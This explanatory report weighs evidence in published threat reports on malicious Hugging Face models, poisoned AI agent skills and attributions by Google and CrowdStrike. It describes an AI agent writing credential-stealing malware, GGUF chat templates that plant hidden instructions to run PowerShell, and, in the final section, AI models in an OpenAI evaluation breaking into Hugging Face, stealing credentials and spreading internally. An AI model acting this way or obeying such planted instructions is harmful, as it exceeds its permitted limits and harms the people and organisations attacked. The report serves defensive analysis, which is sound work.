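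A year later, ReversingLabs made the second early find, the pair of models that Karlo Zanki thought looked more like a proof of concept. The company called it "nullifAI". Both models contained a reverse shell, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the disclosure, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry *nullifAI*.

Other accounts can easily omit Zanki's doubt. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that the models "have opened a reverse shell on infected systems", which implies that some systems were infected. The CNCF entry has a field for the type of compromise, although ReversingLabs found two files and no compromised user.

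### The fake OpenAI repository

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched an infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and similar data. On other systems the attack failed silently.

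When HiddenLayer ran the infostealer on a test machine, the malware packed up the data it had collected and sent it to the attacker's server, so this was clearly more than a proof of concept. HiddenLayer also found six older repositories, uploaded on 24 April by the account anthfu, with a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same web address.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence for the likes is strong. All but ten of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns: a first name, a last name and three digits (504 accounts), or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts). HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown for the downloads, but an attacker who faked likes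 had good reason to fake downloads too.

Even a real download would not have infected a computer by itself, because the user still had to run the script on Windows. HiddenLayer told anyone who had done so to treat the machine as fully compromised, but it did not identify anyone who had.

News sites reported the find differently. The Hacker News (2026) included both the figure of 244,000 downloads and the suspicion that it was inflated. Cyber Security News reported 244 downloads and 77 likes in under an hour. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) attributed the malware "with medium confidence" to Silver Fox, a Chinese group, and identified it as a remote-control program called ValleyRAT or Winos 4.0.

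HiddenLayer's analysis doesn't support that attribution. It describes the final program as an infostealer and names no group. It also reports that one of the attacker's domains had hosted a different program in April, which contacted a server known from an earlier Winos 4.0 campaign. From this HiddenLayer concluded that the campaigns were "possibly linked". The attribution conflates the two programs and turns a possible link between campaigns into a named culprit.

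### How Hugging Face counts a download

Could an attacker really fake 244,000 downloads? The way Hugging Face counts makes it look fairly easy.

A model often consists of many files, so counting every file would greatly exaggerate its use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub's servers instead count requests for particular "query files". For many models this is config.json, a small settings file. A contributor to the hub's forum explains in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the count includes both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as its size. The download count can therefore rise without anyone receiving the model's weights.

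Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets than for models. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes counts as a single download. For models, the hub counts requests for query files instead, so a simple script that repeatedly requests config.json could probably run up a large total. Hugging Face may filter out some of this traffic. Forum users have seen the all-time totals of several models fall from one day to the next, which could reflect such filtering or an ordinary correction, but outsiders can't tell which.

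The download count can also be too low. Another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, explains that a download isn't counted when a program fetches the weights but not the query file. A repository without a recognised query file can show zero downloads even if people use it.

For GGUF, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers, the hub counts requests for the GGUF files. A repository may offer the same model in several sizes, so one person who copies the whole repository can add several downloads to the count.

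Hugging Face may count a query about a settings file as a download, so its download counts are an even poorer guide to the number of victims than PyPI's.

### The Qwen2 impostors

Attackers have repeatedly used the name of Qwen2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March 2026 the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, described a "Qwen2" repository with no model in it, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when halaali198 reported it, and Hugging Face has since removed it. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July, reports further pickle-based models on the hub that ran commands when loaded. (The .pth in its title is a common ending for PyTorch model files, which have nothing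 to do with the Python start-up files of the same name.)

Pluto Security's find in October was much bigger, with 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's report. The repositories targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user had switched on trust_remote_code, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

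The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. Of these, 28,412 were of qwen2-tiny, a repository that contained no model. Pluto warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers.

Pluto also found evidence that the code had run. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

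The wallet shows that machines had mined for the attacker, but not whose they were or how the miner got onto them. The nine machines are stronger evidence, since a cluster that loads a poisoned model would behave in just this way. Together, the wallet and the machines put Pluto's find well above the others on the levels of claim. The malicious code ran, very probably on someone else's machines, and did some harm by stealing computing time.

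However, the harm looks small for 28,412 downloads. The $5,000 comes to about 18 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads never led to a miner that ran for long.

After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but another 19 repositories from the same campaign appeared within days. Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by the time Pluto published, but a copy was still available under another account.

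### An AI agent that stole from itself

The malicious model JFrog found on 24 November 2026 is unusual because its only known victim was the attacker. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a new account that published a fake version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code enabled would have run a script that collected passwords and keys from the server and saved them to a repository the attacker controlled on Hugging Face.

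Fourteen seconds after the upload, the script ran on the machine that had created it. The data it sent back included an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from this data, with high confidence, that the author was an AI agent called ARTEX, built for offensive security work and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, whose script looked for folders and services that seemed to belong to one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

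This seems more likely to have been an attack still in testing than a proof of concept. The leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, and the second model was aimed at a specific kind of target. However, some of the files had names like "modeling_evil.py", which an attacker trying to blend in would probably not choose.

JFrog found no real victims, which is better evidence than usual that there were none. Most researchers can't see where stolen data ends up, so they wouldn't know about victims if there were any. Here the data was supposed to go to two Hugging Face repositories, and JFrog could see that both were empty. Unless the agent had another channel that JFrog missed, probably nobody's data was stolen in the few hours the models were online.

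### Agent skills, and hubs as storage

AI agents have their own supply chain. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, can load "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people share on a public registry called ClawHub to teach agents new tasks. The security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 developer accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. The Next Web (2026) reported 341 in what it described as one coordinated campaign, and BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks Amid AI Governance* gives JFrog's count as 969. These counts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and none of them measures how many agents installed a malicious skill. The attackers only uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face and ClawHub through ordinary accounts, although The Next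 Web's phrase "systematically compromised" suggests that someone broke into the hubs.

Some malware on a model hub has nothing to do with models. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* reported that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web pages and apps hosted on the hub) and 1,559 GitHub repositories advertised fake cheats to video game players. One installer contained a Windows infostealer. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) described a malicious npm package whose operator used Hugging Face to distribute malware and store stolen data. Its victims were JavaScript developers, who might never have heard of the hub. Such cases should count as abuse of Hugging Face, but not as attacks on people who use its models.

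### Malspark and the "2400+ victims"

On 27 November 2026, malspark, a small security project, published *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The report is useful for practising how to judge threat reports because its evidence is unusually open and its headline goes well beyond that evidence.

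A GGUF file contains a model's weights and usually a chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that the user never sees. The company Pillar Security demonstrated this attack in the lab in July 2025, and Düzgün reports that attackers have since used it on Hugging Face.

The account Mir2k published two models with a Windows trojan stored after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models ignore. The trojan can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. The trojan started only if the user copied and ran that line.

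The account timdedid published three identical models aimed at AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had access to PowerShell and the model followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose remains unknown.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two Mir2k models and a combined 482 for the three from timdedid.

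The account uploaded the Mir2k models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and added the PowerShell line only on 26 November. People who downloaded a model before then received the trojan but nothing that would start it. If downloads had come in at a steady rate, well over half of the 1,946 Mir2k copies would have lacked the PowerShell line. The true share could be higher or lower, because nobody has published the downloads by day.

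| Level | What the evidence supports | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Programs that run GGUF models apply the template in the file, as lab studies had shown. | Nothing more needed |
| Malicious artefact | Five models on Hugging Face and a copy elsewhere, with published hashes. | A second full analysis by someone with the files |
| Download | 2,428 counted downloads by 27 November. | Daily counts, with repeat requests removed |
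| Execution | No case outside a researcher's hands. | The trojan's files on a user's computer, or an agent's log with the download command |
| Compromised victim | None identified. | Records from the attacker's server, or a user whose passwords the trojan sent out |
| Harm | None identified. | An emptied wallet or misused account that an investigator can trace to the trojan |

So the headline claims that victims were compromised, but the evidence shows only downloads. Düzgün is more careful in the text, where he notes that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and concludes that at most 2,428 users were affected.

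The count of 2,428 downloads isn't quite safe as an upper limit on the number of infected people, because one person can share a model with a whole team, and the count leaves out later downloads and copies on other sites. Still, the number of infected people is probably far below 2,428 and could well be zero. To start the Mir2k trojan, a user had to download the right version, run it on Windows and then paste an unexplained command into PowerShell. The timdedid models needed no pasting, but they could harm only people who connected them to an agent with PowerShell access.

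Wallet evidence, which helped Pluto, would be harder to get here. The trojan mines Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who receives what, so outsiders can't simply look up the attacker's income.

### What happened to the find in other people's hands

Local Model Watch (2026), in *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口*, told Japanese readers that an investigation had reported harm from the tampered templates, but gave the article a tag meaning "unconfirmed". By contrast, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, noticed that the headline and the text did not match and told German readers that the number of infected computers was unknown.

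Accounts also vary on whether the models were still online because they describe different days. Düzgün listed all five as online on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them. Cornelißen queried the hub's public interface on 29 November and also found them disabled. ThreatRoundup wrote on 2 December that the models were "still online" as of 27 November.

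Faisal's headline wrongly gives 2,428 as the number of downloads "before takedown". The article itself reports that a check on 28 November had found a total of 2,807. The extra 379 came in about a day after Düzgün published. Some were probably by researchers and journalists who wanted to look at the files, so the later figure is an even worse guide to the number of victims than the earlier one.

Cornelißen found that one of timdedid's models was still available on 29 November, after the takedown, in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. It had 173 downloads there, which Hugging Face's total does not include.

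### Checking a find from the outside

Cornelißen's check of the Ollama copy shows that a reader can verify some findings without handling malware. Ollama publishes a manifest for each model, which lists its files and their hashes. Cornelißen requested only the manifest and compared the model file's hash with the one Düzgün had published. The hashes matched, so it was the same file.

Someone still has to open a matching file and read the template, or analyse the program inside, to prove that the file is malicious. A mismatch proves even less than a match, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash. When Mir2k rewrote the templates on 26 November, the hashes of both model files changed. A company that searched its disks only for the final versions would miss the earlier ones, which also contained the trojan. The hash of the trojan itself, which ThreatRoundup reproduces,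 helps when someone finds the unpacked program on a computer.

Once a hub has disabled a repository, outsiders can't download the files to repeat the analysis, but copies sometimes survive. In analyzing a separate incident involving Hugging Face, HiddenLayer found that the hub had sent all the files to VirusTotal, a service that stores and scans suspicious files. Paying subscribers could still download them there. With a hash from the original report, a subscriber can look up the exact file and check the report's description of it.

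Server addresses are the most useful indicators for finding victims. HiddenLayer listed the domains and IP address that the fake OpenAI repository's malware used, and a company can search its network logs for them. If one of its computers contacted the server that received stolen data, the malware almost certainly ran on that computer. Most of these reports lack such evidence of execution. Some addresses are weaker evidence, though. The timdedid script was stored on a WordPress site that the attacker had broken into, so a visit to that site could be innocent.

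Companies have few other ways to find out whether they were affected. Hugging Face's download statistics show organisations how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories they used. A security team that reads about a malicious model has to search its own disks and logs. Cornelißen also warns that finding no traces doesn't prove that nothing happened. This is one reason a lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there were none.

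Confirmation from the hub is useful because the hub is a separate party with access to the original files. Hugging Face told HiddenLayer that the fake OpenAI repository had broken its terms of service. This confirms that the repository existed and that the hub objected to it, but not that anyone ran the script. A hub may also remove files that did no harm.

An outsider can't confirm that Pluto saw nine machines start mining, and can't see the data that led JFrog to ARTEX unless JFrog shares it. For such claims, readers have to rely on the finder's record and on how carefully the finder words the rest of the report. Pluto's warning about its own download count is a good sign of that care.

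### Which attacks come to light

Published finds are a poor sample of attacks because many of them depended on a mistake or on publicity. JFrog learned about the ARTEX agent because it had stolen from itself. Pluto found the first wave of Qwen2 impostors through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. HiddenLayer's find was at the top of the trending list. On PyPI, Callum McMahon noticed the LiteLLM malware only because a bug froze the laptop. An attacker who tests the code properly and settles for a few hundred downloads would be much harder to notice, and these reports do not show how many such attackers there are.

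A scan's results also depend on what it looks for. Düzgün's scan analysed 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden in GGUF files, and the article introduces a free tool, gguf-radar, that detects exactly these two things. From this Faisal concluded that "only five repositories were malicious" out of 3.27 million. But those five were found by one method on one day, and a search of templates and GGUF files would not be expected to catch a poisoned pickle, or a Python script like those in Pluto's 31 repositories.

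Someone also has to decide that a find is worth writing up. According to BriefGlance, JFrog's 2026 annual report counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, and only a small fraction of them can have received their own articles. An AI agent that leaks its own passwords makes a good story, as does a fake OpenAI model with 244,000 downloads. Most of the companies involved also sell protection against what they find. This doesn't make the individual finds less real, since anyone with the files can check them. But a reader can't tell from five well-publicised cases in one year whether malicious models are becoming more common, or how likely the next download is to contain one.

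## Intelligence assessments of who attacks and why

Google and CrowdStrike, which sells security monitoring, run teams that investigate many break-ins and track individual groups of attackers for months. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying data, so readers have to work out from the wording which statements describe what the team saw and which are inferences or forecasts.

### Google's report of May 2026

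Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, draws on three sources. The first is Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which sees victims' systems when it investigates break-ins for clients. The second is data from Gemini, Google's AI model, which can show attackers asking it for help. The third is the group's own research, which includes taking malware apart.

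Mandiant's investigations cover only organisations that noticed a break-in and could pay for help, and Gemini data doesn't cover attackers who use another company's model. Google sometimes relies on inference for those attackers. For instance, it states with high confidence that criminals used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in an administration tool, although it doesn't think they used Gemini. It bases this on the attack code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Readers can assess the claim because Google gives its reasons.

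Most of the report concerns attackers who use AI. In the shorter part on AI as a target, Google's main finding is that attackers in early 2026 had no breakthrough way around the "core security logic" of frontier models, the most capable ones. They relied on "traditional supply chain tactics", such as hiding code in popular libraries or distributing doctored configuration files.

The first half of that finding supports only a limited conclusion. Google doesn't define "core security logic", and the same report describes attackers who posed as security experts to get Gemini's help in finding flaws in routers, so the phrase can't mean that models resist every trick. Google also sees far more of what happens to Gemini than to its competitors' models. The second half is better supported, because maintainers and independent researchers have documented the same tactics from their own evidence.

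Google also calls the AI software ecosystem "a primary target for exploitation", but it does not count attacks on AI software or compare them with attacks on other software. Its two main examples are malicious skills for the OpenClaw agent, a route it describes as "opportunistic by nature", and the campaign by TeamPCP.

### What Google knows about TeamPCP

Google uses the name UNC6780 for TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks on Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM. The May report describes a business that starts with stolen credentials and ends in extortion, but Google's statements about that business have different kinds of support.

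| Kind of statement | What Google wrote | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A credential stealer, SANDCLOCK, took Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build environments. Intruders tried to move from compromised AI software into wider networks. | Mandiant's "numerous" investigations and forensic data |
| Claimed by the group | TeamPCP was responsible for the compromises. | The group's own announcements, alongside technical links that others published |
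| Stated without a basis | The group made money from the credentials through partnerships with ransomware and data-extortion groups. | None given in May |
| Possible | Thieves could gain AI keys, or use a victim's own AI systems to find and remove sensitive data. | Reasoning from what the access would allow |

Even the statements about what Google observed are hard to check. Google doesn't say how many investigations it means by "numerous", or how many attempts to reach wider networks succeeded. The report matches the group's methods to MITRE's catalogues but gives no file hashes or server addresses for the LiteLLM attack. Its list of affected projects names LiteLLM and BerriAI separately, although BerriAI is the company that makes LiteLLM, so a tally of the names counts one victim twice.

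LiteLLM hired Mandiant, which Google owns, after the attack. Google's account of the compromise may rest partly on the same investigation as LiteLLM's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations.

*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), which Google and Mandiant published on 30 July, improves on the May account. In May, Google wrote that the group got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious proposals for code changes. That gets the order wrong for LiteLLM, whose maintainers say the attacker first stole a publishing token through Trivy and then used it to poison the package. Vanderlee and Carrera write that the group's way in varied between incidents. They also write that Google learned of the attempts to reach wider networks from Mandiant's investigations, and that the group sold some stolen data directly.

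The best corroboration comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which draws on a different set of customers. It covers the same campaign but calls the group ALTERED SPIDER. CrowdStrike detected attempts to run the credential stealer on its customers' machines. After the Trivy attack, it also found several cases in which intruders entered victims' cloud accounts within hours, using credentials they had probably obtained through the malware. It reports that the group and its collaborators went on to deploy ransomware and steal data, which supports Google's statement about partnerships. CrowdStrike's diagram of a complete attack is weaker evidence because the company labels it a composite of several intrusions, which makes it unsuitable to cite as an incident.

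One of the possibilities Google raised partly came true in October, when whoever had poisoned LiteLLM again tested whether stolen Amazon logins gave access to AI models. That was theft of a paid service, and neither Google's May report nor Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case in which TeamPCP used a victim's internal AI system against the victim.

### The editions before and after

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes the tracker every few months, and the February edition covered the last quarter of 2025. In a summary, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), Google wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-linked groups. But it had blocked frequent attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities by querying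 it. These were the clearest attempts to take AI itself, and they used the model's normal interface rather than poisoned packages.

Three months later, Google called AI software a primary target. Two cases that came to light after the period covered by the February edition probably explain most of the change. Malicious OpenClaw skills were discovered in early February, and TeamPCP's campaign followed in March. Two prominent cases can justify a warning, but they are too few to establish a trend.

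The later editions lead with attackers' own use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled its 8 September edition "From Prompting to Autonomy", and Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarised it as a warning that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. In the 16 November edition, the group announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), which accompanied that edition, describes Google's own defensive product. The May finding about frontier models describes early 2026, so quoting it as Google's view at the end of the year would be a mistake.

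### How analysts decide who did it

Analysts usually begin attribution by grouping attacks that seem to have the same operator. They connect the group to a country or to particular people later, if at all.

The simplest way to link two attacks is by shared infrastructure, such as a server used in both. This can mislead, because criminals rent servers that other criminals used before them. HiddenLayer relied on shared infrastructure when it tentatively linked the fake OpenAI repository to an earlier campaign.

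Shared code is stronger evidence that the same group carried out two attacks if few people have the code, since anyone can copy malware once it is public. The encryption key that links the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks is stronger evidence than most shared code, because a copycat who reused it would have collected stolen data that only the original group could read.

Analysts also consider behaviour, comparing a group's skill, methods and usual victims with those in the new attack. Claims of responsibility are the weakest evidence on their own, since a group that makes its money from extortion gains from looking dangerous. TeamPCP's claim is believable mainly because technical evidence also links the group to the attack.

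The attack on axios, a JavaScript library for fetching data over the web, shows how analysts combine these clues. In March 2026 somebody took over its maintainer's account and published poisoned versions. Larsen, writing about the work of Google's team, attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that seeks money. The attacker used an updated version of the group's earlier backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access), and the control servers overlapped with the group's.

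CrowdStrike attributed the attack to a group it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA. It judged another North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, less likely because the malware was more advanced than that group's usual tools. CrowdStrike was less sure about the motive. It thought the attacker was "probably" after money and called the intended targets "unclear". The analysis also lists axios at 100,000 downloads a week, while CrowdStrike's other publications list 100 million. The smaller number looks like a mistake, and it doesn't affect the attribution.

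Google and CrowdStrike examined the same poisoned release, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. But each compared it with its own archive of past attacks, and both attributed it to North Korean groups that steal money. Their agreement is reasonably good evidence that the attackers were North Korean and wanted money.

The two companies use different names because each defines its groups from its own data, and the definitions may not match exactly. UNC stands for "uncategorised", and Google assigns a provisional UNC number to a set of related attacks before it has settled who is behind them. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded that Google was tracking TeamPCP as UNC6780 by 8 April. By the end of July, Google had given UNC1069 a full name, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, while TeamPCP still had its number.

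CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named groups, plus over 150 clusters of activity that don't yet meet its standard for a name. Its names include its judgement of who the attackers are: PANDA means China, CHOLLIMA means North Korea and SPIDER means criminals. Someone who replaces "UNC6780" with "ALTERED SPIDER" adds the conclusion that the attackers are criminals.

Lists of aliases may also mix a group's names with those of its tools or partners. Hive Pro's *TeamPCP's Automated Supply Chain* (2026) gives CipherForce as another name for TeamPCP, whereas CrowdStrike uses the name for ransomware that the group and its collaborators deployed.

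Partnerships also mean that different groups can carry out different parts of an attack, so evidence about who wrote the malware doesn't show who used a stolen password. TeamPCP may have poisoned LiteLLM, sold a password to someone else, and never attacked the company that the buyer went on to extort. Mercor's case could fit that pattern, since LAPSUS$ was the group that claimed to hold the company's data.

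### The 58% figure

In its report on the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to groups linked to China, a figure that is widely repeated. It named five groups that targeted technology more than any other industry.

One online summary turned this into a claim that AI infrastructure was the target in 58% of attacks. But the percentage describes who the intruders were, not what they wanted. If a Chinese group breaks into the mail server of a company that makes payroll software, the intrusion counts towards the 58% even though it has nothing to do with AI. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike's technology sector includes computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. The summary also dropped the words "state-sponsored", although the 58% excludes criminals,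 who carried out 65% of the hands-on intrusions against the sector.

The figure needs care even as a statement about attackers, because it excludes a very active group. TechInformed gives the full breakdown as 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia, and reports that CrowdStrike left out FAMOUS CHOLLIMA because the group's volume would have skewed the results. The group, which gets North Koreans hired into remote IT jobs under false identities, accounted for 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions against the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand.

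CrowdStrike's podcast page describes the 58% as a share of interactive intrusions as well. The two numbers add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. If both count the same kind of intrusion, putting FAMOUS CHOLLIMA back in would reduce China's share to

0.585 × (100% − 47%) ≈ 31%.

The total may also be small, since the four published shares fit 41 intrusions split 24, 9, 6 and 2. CrowdStrike doesn't give the total in its blog or press release, and it could be much larger. If it is 41, reclassifying two or three cases would shift China's share by several percentage points.

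In its blog, CrowdStrike reasons that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for the Chinese groups because China wants technological self-sufficiency. But its descriptions of the groups' activity don't mention a stolen model, training data or a poisoned machine-learning package. SUNRISE PANDA targeted mail systems that might give access to government communications. MURKY PANDA tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations, mostly American, and WARP PANDA exploited flaws to keep long-term access to North American technology companies.

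The CrowdStrike press release is much firmer, claiming in its headline that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". Softprom, a company promoting the report, goes further and says that attackers are systematically targeting AI research labs, model providers and AI chip supply chains. The claim grows stronger from one text to the next without any new evidence. The published cases support only a claim of espionage against technology companies in general, though Chinese groups may well want AI secrets and would presumably take any they found.

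CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* describes how STARDUST CHOLLIMA tricked an employee of Mastra, which makes a framework for building AI agents, during a video call. The group then added a malicious dependency to at least 131 of Mastra's packages. The report uses the case as an example of attacks that start from a developer's stolen identity. CrowdStrike's August press release says it shows that AI has become a "high-value target", and mistakenly refers to "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks" instead of 131 packages from one framework. The full report is the better source on both points.

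### What governments add

Governments could in principle check such claims against secret intelligence or seized computers, but they have published little relevant to machine-learning software. A Royal Australian Air Force page on state-linked hacking repeats CrowdStrike's findings, so it shouldn't count as a second source. No separate US federal advisory on the Trivy flaw had appeared by late April 2026, according to a SANS diary reproduced in OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026).

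The US National Security Agency and its partners, which have their own sources, issued an advisory in August 2025. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* reports that the advisory lists telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks among the targets of Chinese state hackers. The absence of AI from that list is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's reading, because the advisory dates from early in the period CrowdStrike covers and concerns particular kinds of network.

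Criminal investigations are more informative about North Korea. TechInformed reports that the US Justice Department found North Korean workers had obtained remote IT jobs at more than 100 American companies. The FBI has warned that such workers stole proprietary data and earned money for the regime. These findings support CrowdStrike's account of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, and they come from investigators who can compel companies to hand over records. They also mean that the most active state-linked group in the technology sector mainly sought income. The Australian charges against two alleged members of TeamPCP go further than any company's report because they name people whose guilt a court can test.

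### Did attackers choose AI?

If attackers deliberately choose machine-learning projects, they should attack them more often than other software that is equally popular and well defended and holds as many passwords. Neither Google nor CrowdStrike has published such a comparison, so whether the choice is deliberate has to be judged from what each group attacked and what it took.

TeamPCP looks largely opportunistic. Hive Pro first saw the group in July 2025, attacking container systems and build pipelines, and lists its target industries as "All". The *TeamPCP* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a mixture of security and AI tools among its victims. When the group resumed its attacks in April 2026 after a 26-day pause, it hit Checkmarx again, along with a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden and xinference, a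 package for running AI models. Most of these tools run where developers keep valuable credentials.

The group's malware makes it even less likely that the group chose many of its victims deliberately. According to CrowdStrike, the malware can use stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages without anyone directing it. In May the group compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day. At that speed, the next victim is often whoever's publishing token was on the last infected machine. CrowdStrike lists cloud keys, build secrets and cryptocurrency wallets among the things the malware looked for, but doesn't separately mention keys to AI services.

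STARDUST CHOLLIMA's record is similar. Before attacking Mastra, it poisoned software from the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX, then axios, a package almost any kind of company might use. Google helped axios victims in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. The group may have chosen Mastra as a deliberate move into AI, or because it was another popular package and an employee was willing to take a video call.

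Attackers can also use AI tools to reach companies in other industries. In early 2026 FAMOUS CHOLLIMA targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies by sharing projects that ran malicious commands when a developer opened them in an AI-centred code editor. CrowdStrike files the campaign under the ATLAS entry "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which correctly describes the method, but counting every case under that entry as an attack on AI companies would misstate the motive.

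CrowdStrike found that npm, the JavaScript registry, accounted for 87% of the malicious packages it identified in the first half of 2026. Machine-learning developers work mostly in Python, so most of those npm packages were probably meant for other people. But package counts don't measure damage, and a single poisoned LiteLLM release can do more harm than hundreds of obscure npm uploads.

The strongest evidence for deliberate targeting concerns access to AI models. In May 2026, CrowdStrike investigated an intruder who used a stolen cloud identity to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. The requests varied so much in length, model and region that CrowdStrike thinks the intruder was probably passing on requests from paying customers. Someone who resells stolen access has good reason to attack software that stores AI keys, and the intruder at LiteLLM in October did search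 mainly for such keys. CrowdStrike doesn't say how the cloud identity was stolen, so its case supports the motive but doesn't show that these thieves get in through poisoned packages.

On this evidence, the large groups seem to choose software for its many users and the credentials they can reach through it. AI projects increasingly have both, and the access these projects hold is worth money. State-sponsored theft of models through poisoned packages is plausible, but neither company has published a case of it.

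### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a break-in at the company. A malicious dataset had run code on a server that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, gaining access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published software was clean.

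The company concluded from more than 17,000 recorded actions that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole campaign, apparently using a framework built for security research. It didn't know who was responsible, and it said plainly that it didn't know which AI model was involved.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation.

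An analyst asked on 16 July to identify the attacker could easily have been wrong. The intruder stole credentials, moved control of the operation between public services and left decoy activity, which would all be consistent with a criminal gang or a state. Because the victim was the best-known model hub in the world, deliberate targeting of AI would have seemed an obvious motive. The usual methods would have helped little, because no known criminal group had servers, code or habits that could match the intruder's.

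Hugging Face's guesses were incomplete. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, but did not mention the possibility of a developer's own models under internal test. The disclosure also refers throughout to an "attacker" and an "adversary", which are normal terms for describing an intrusion but imply a hostile purpose that the logs couldn't establish.

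OpenAI's announcement was a claim of responsibility, like TeamPCP's, but it deserves much more trust. OpenAI had the records of its own evaluation, and admitting to a break-in at another company could only hurt its reputation, while TeamPCP had an interest in taking credit.

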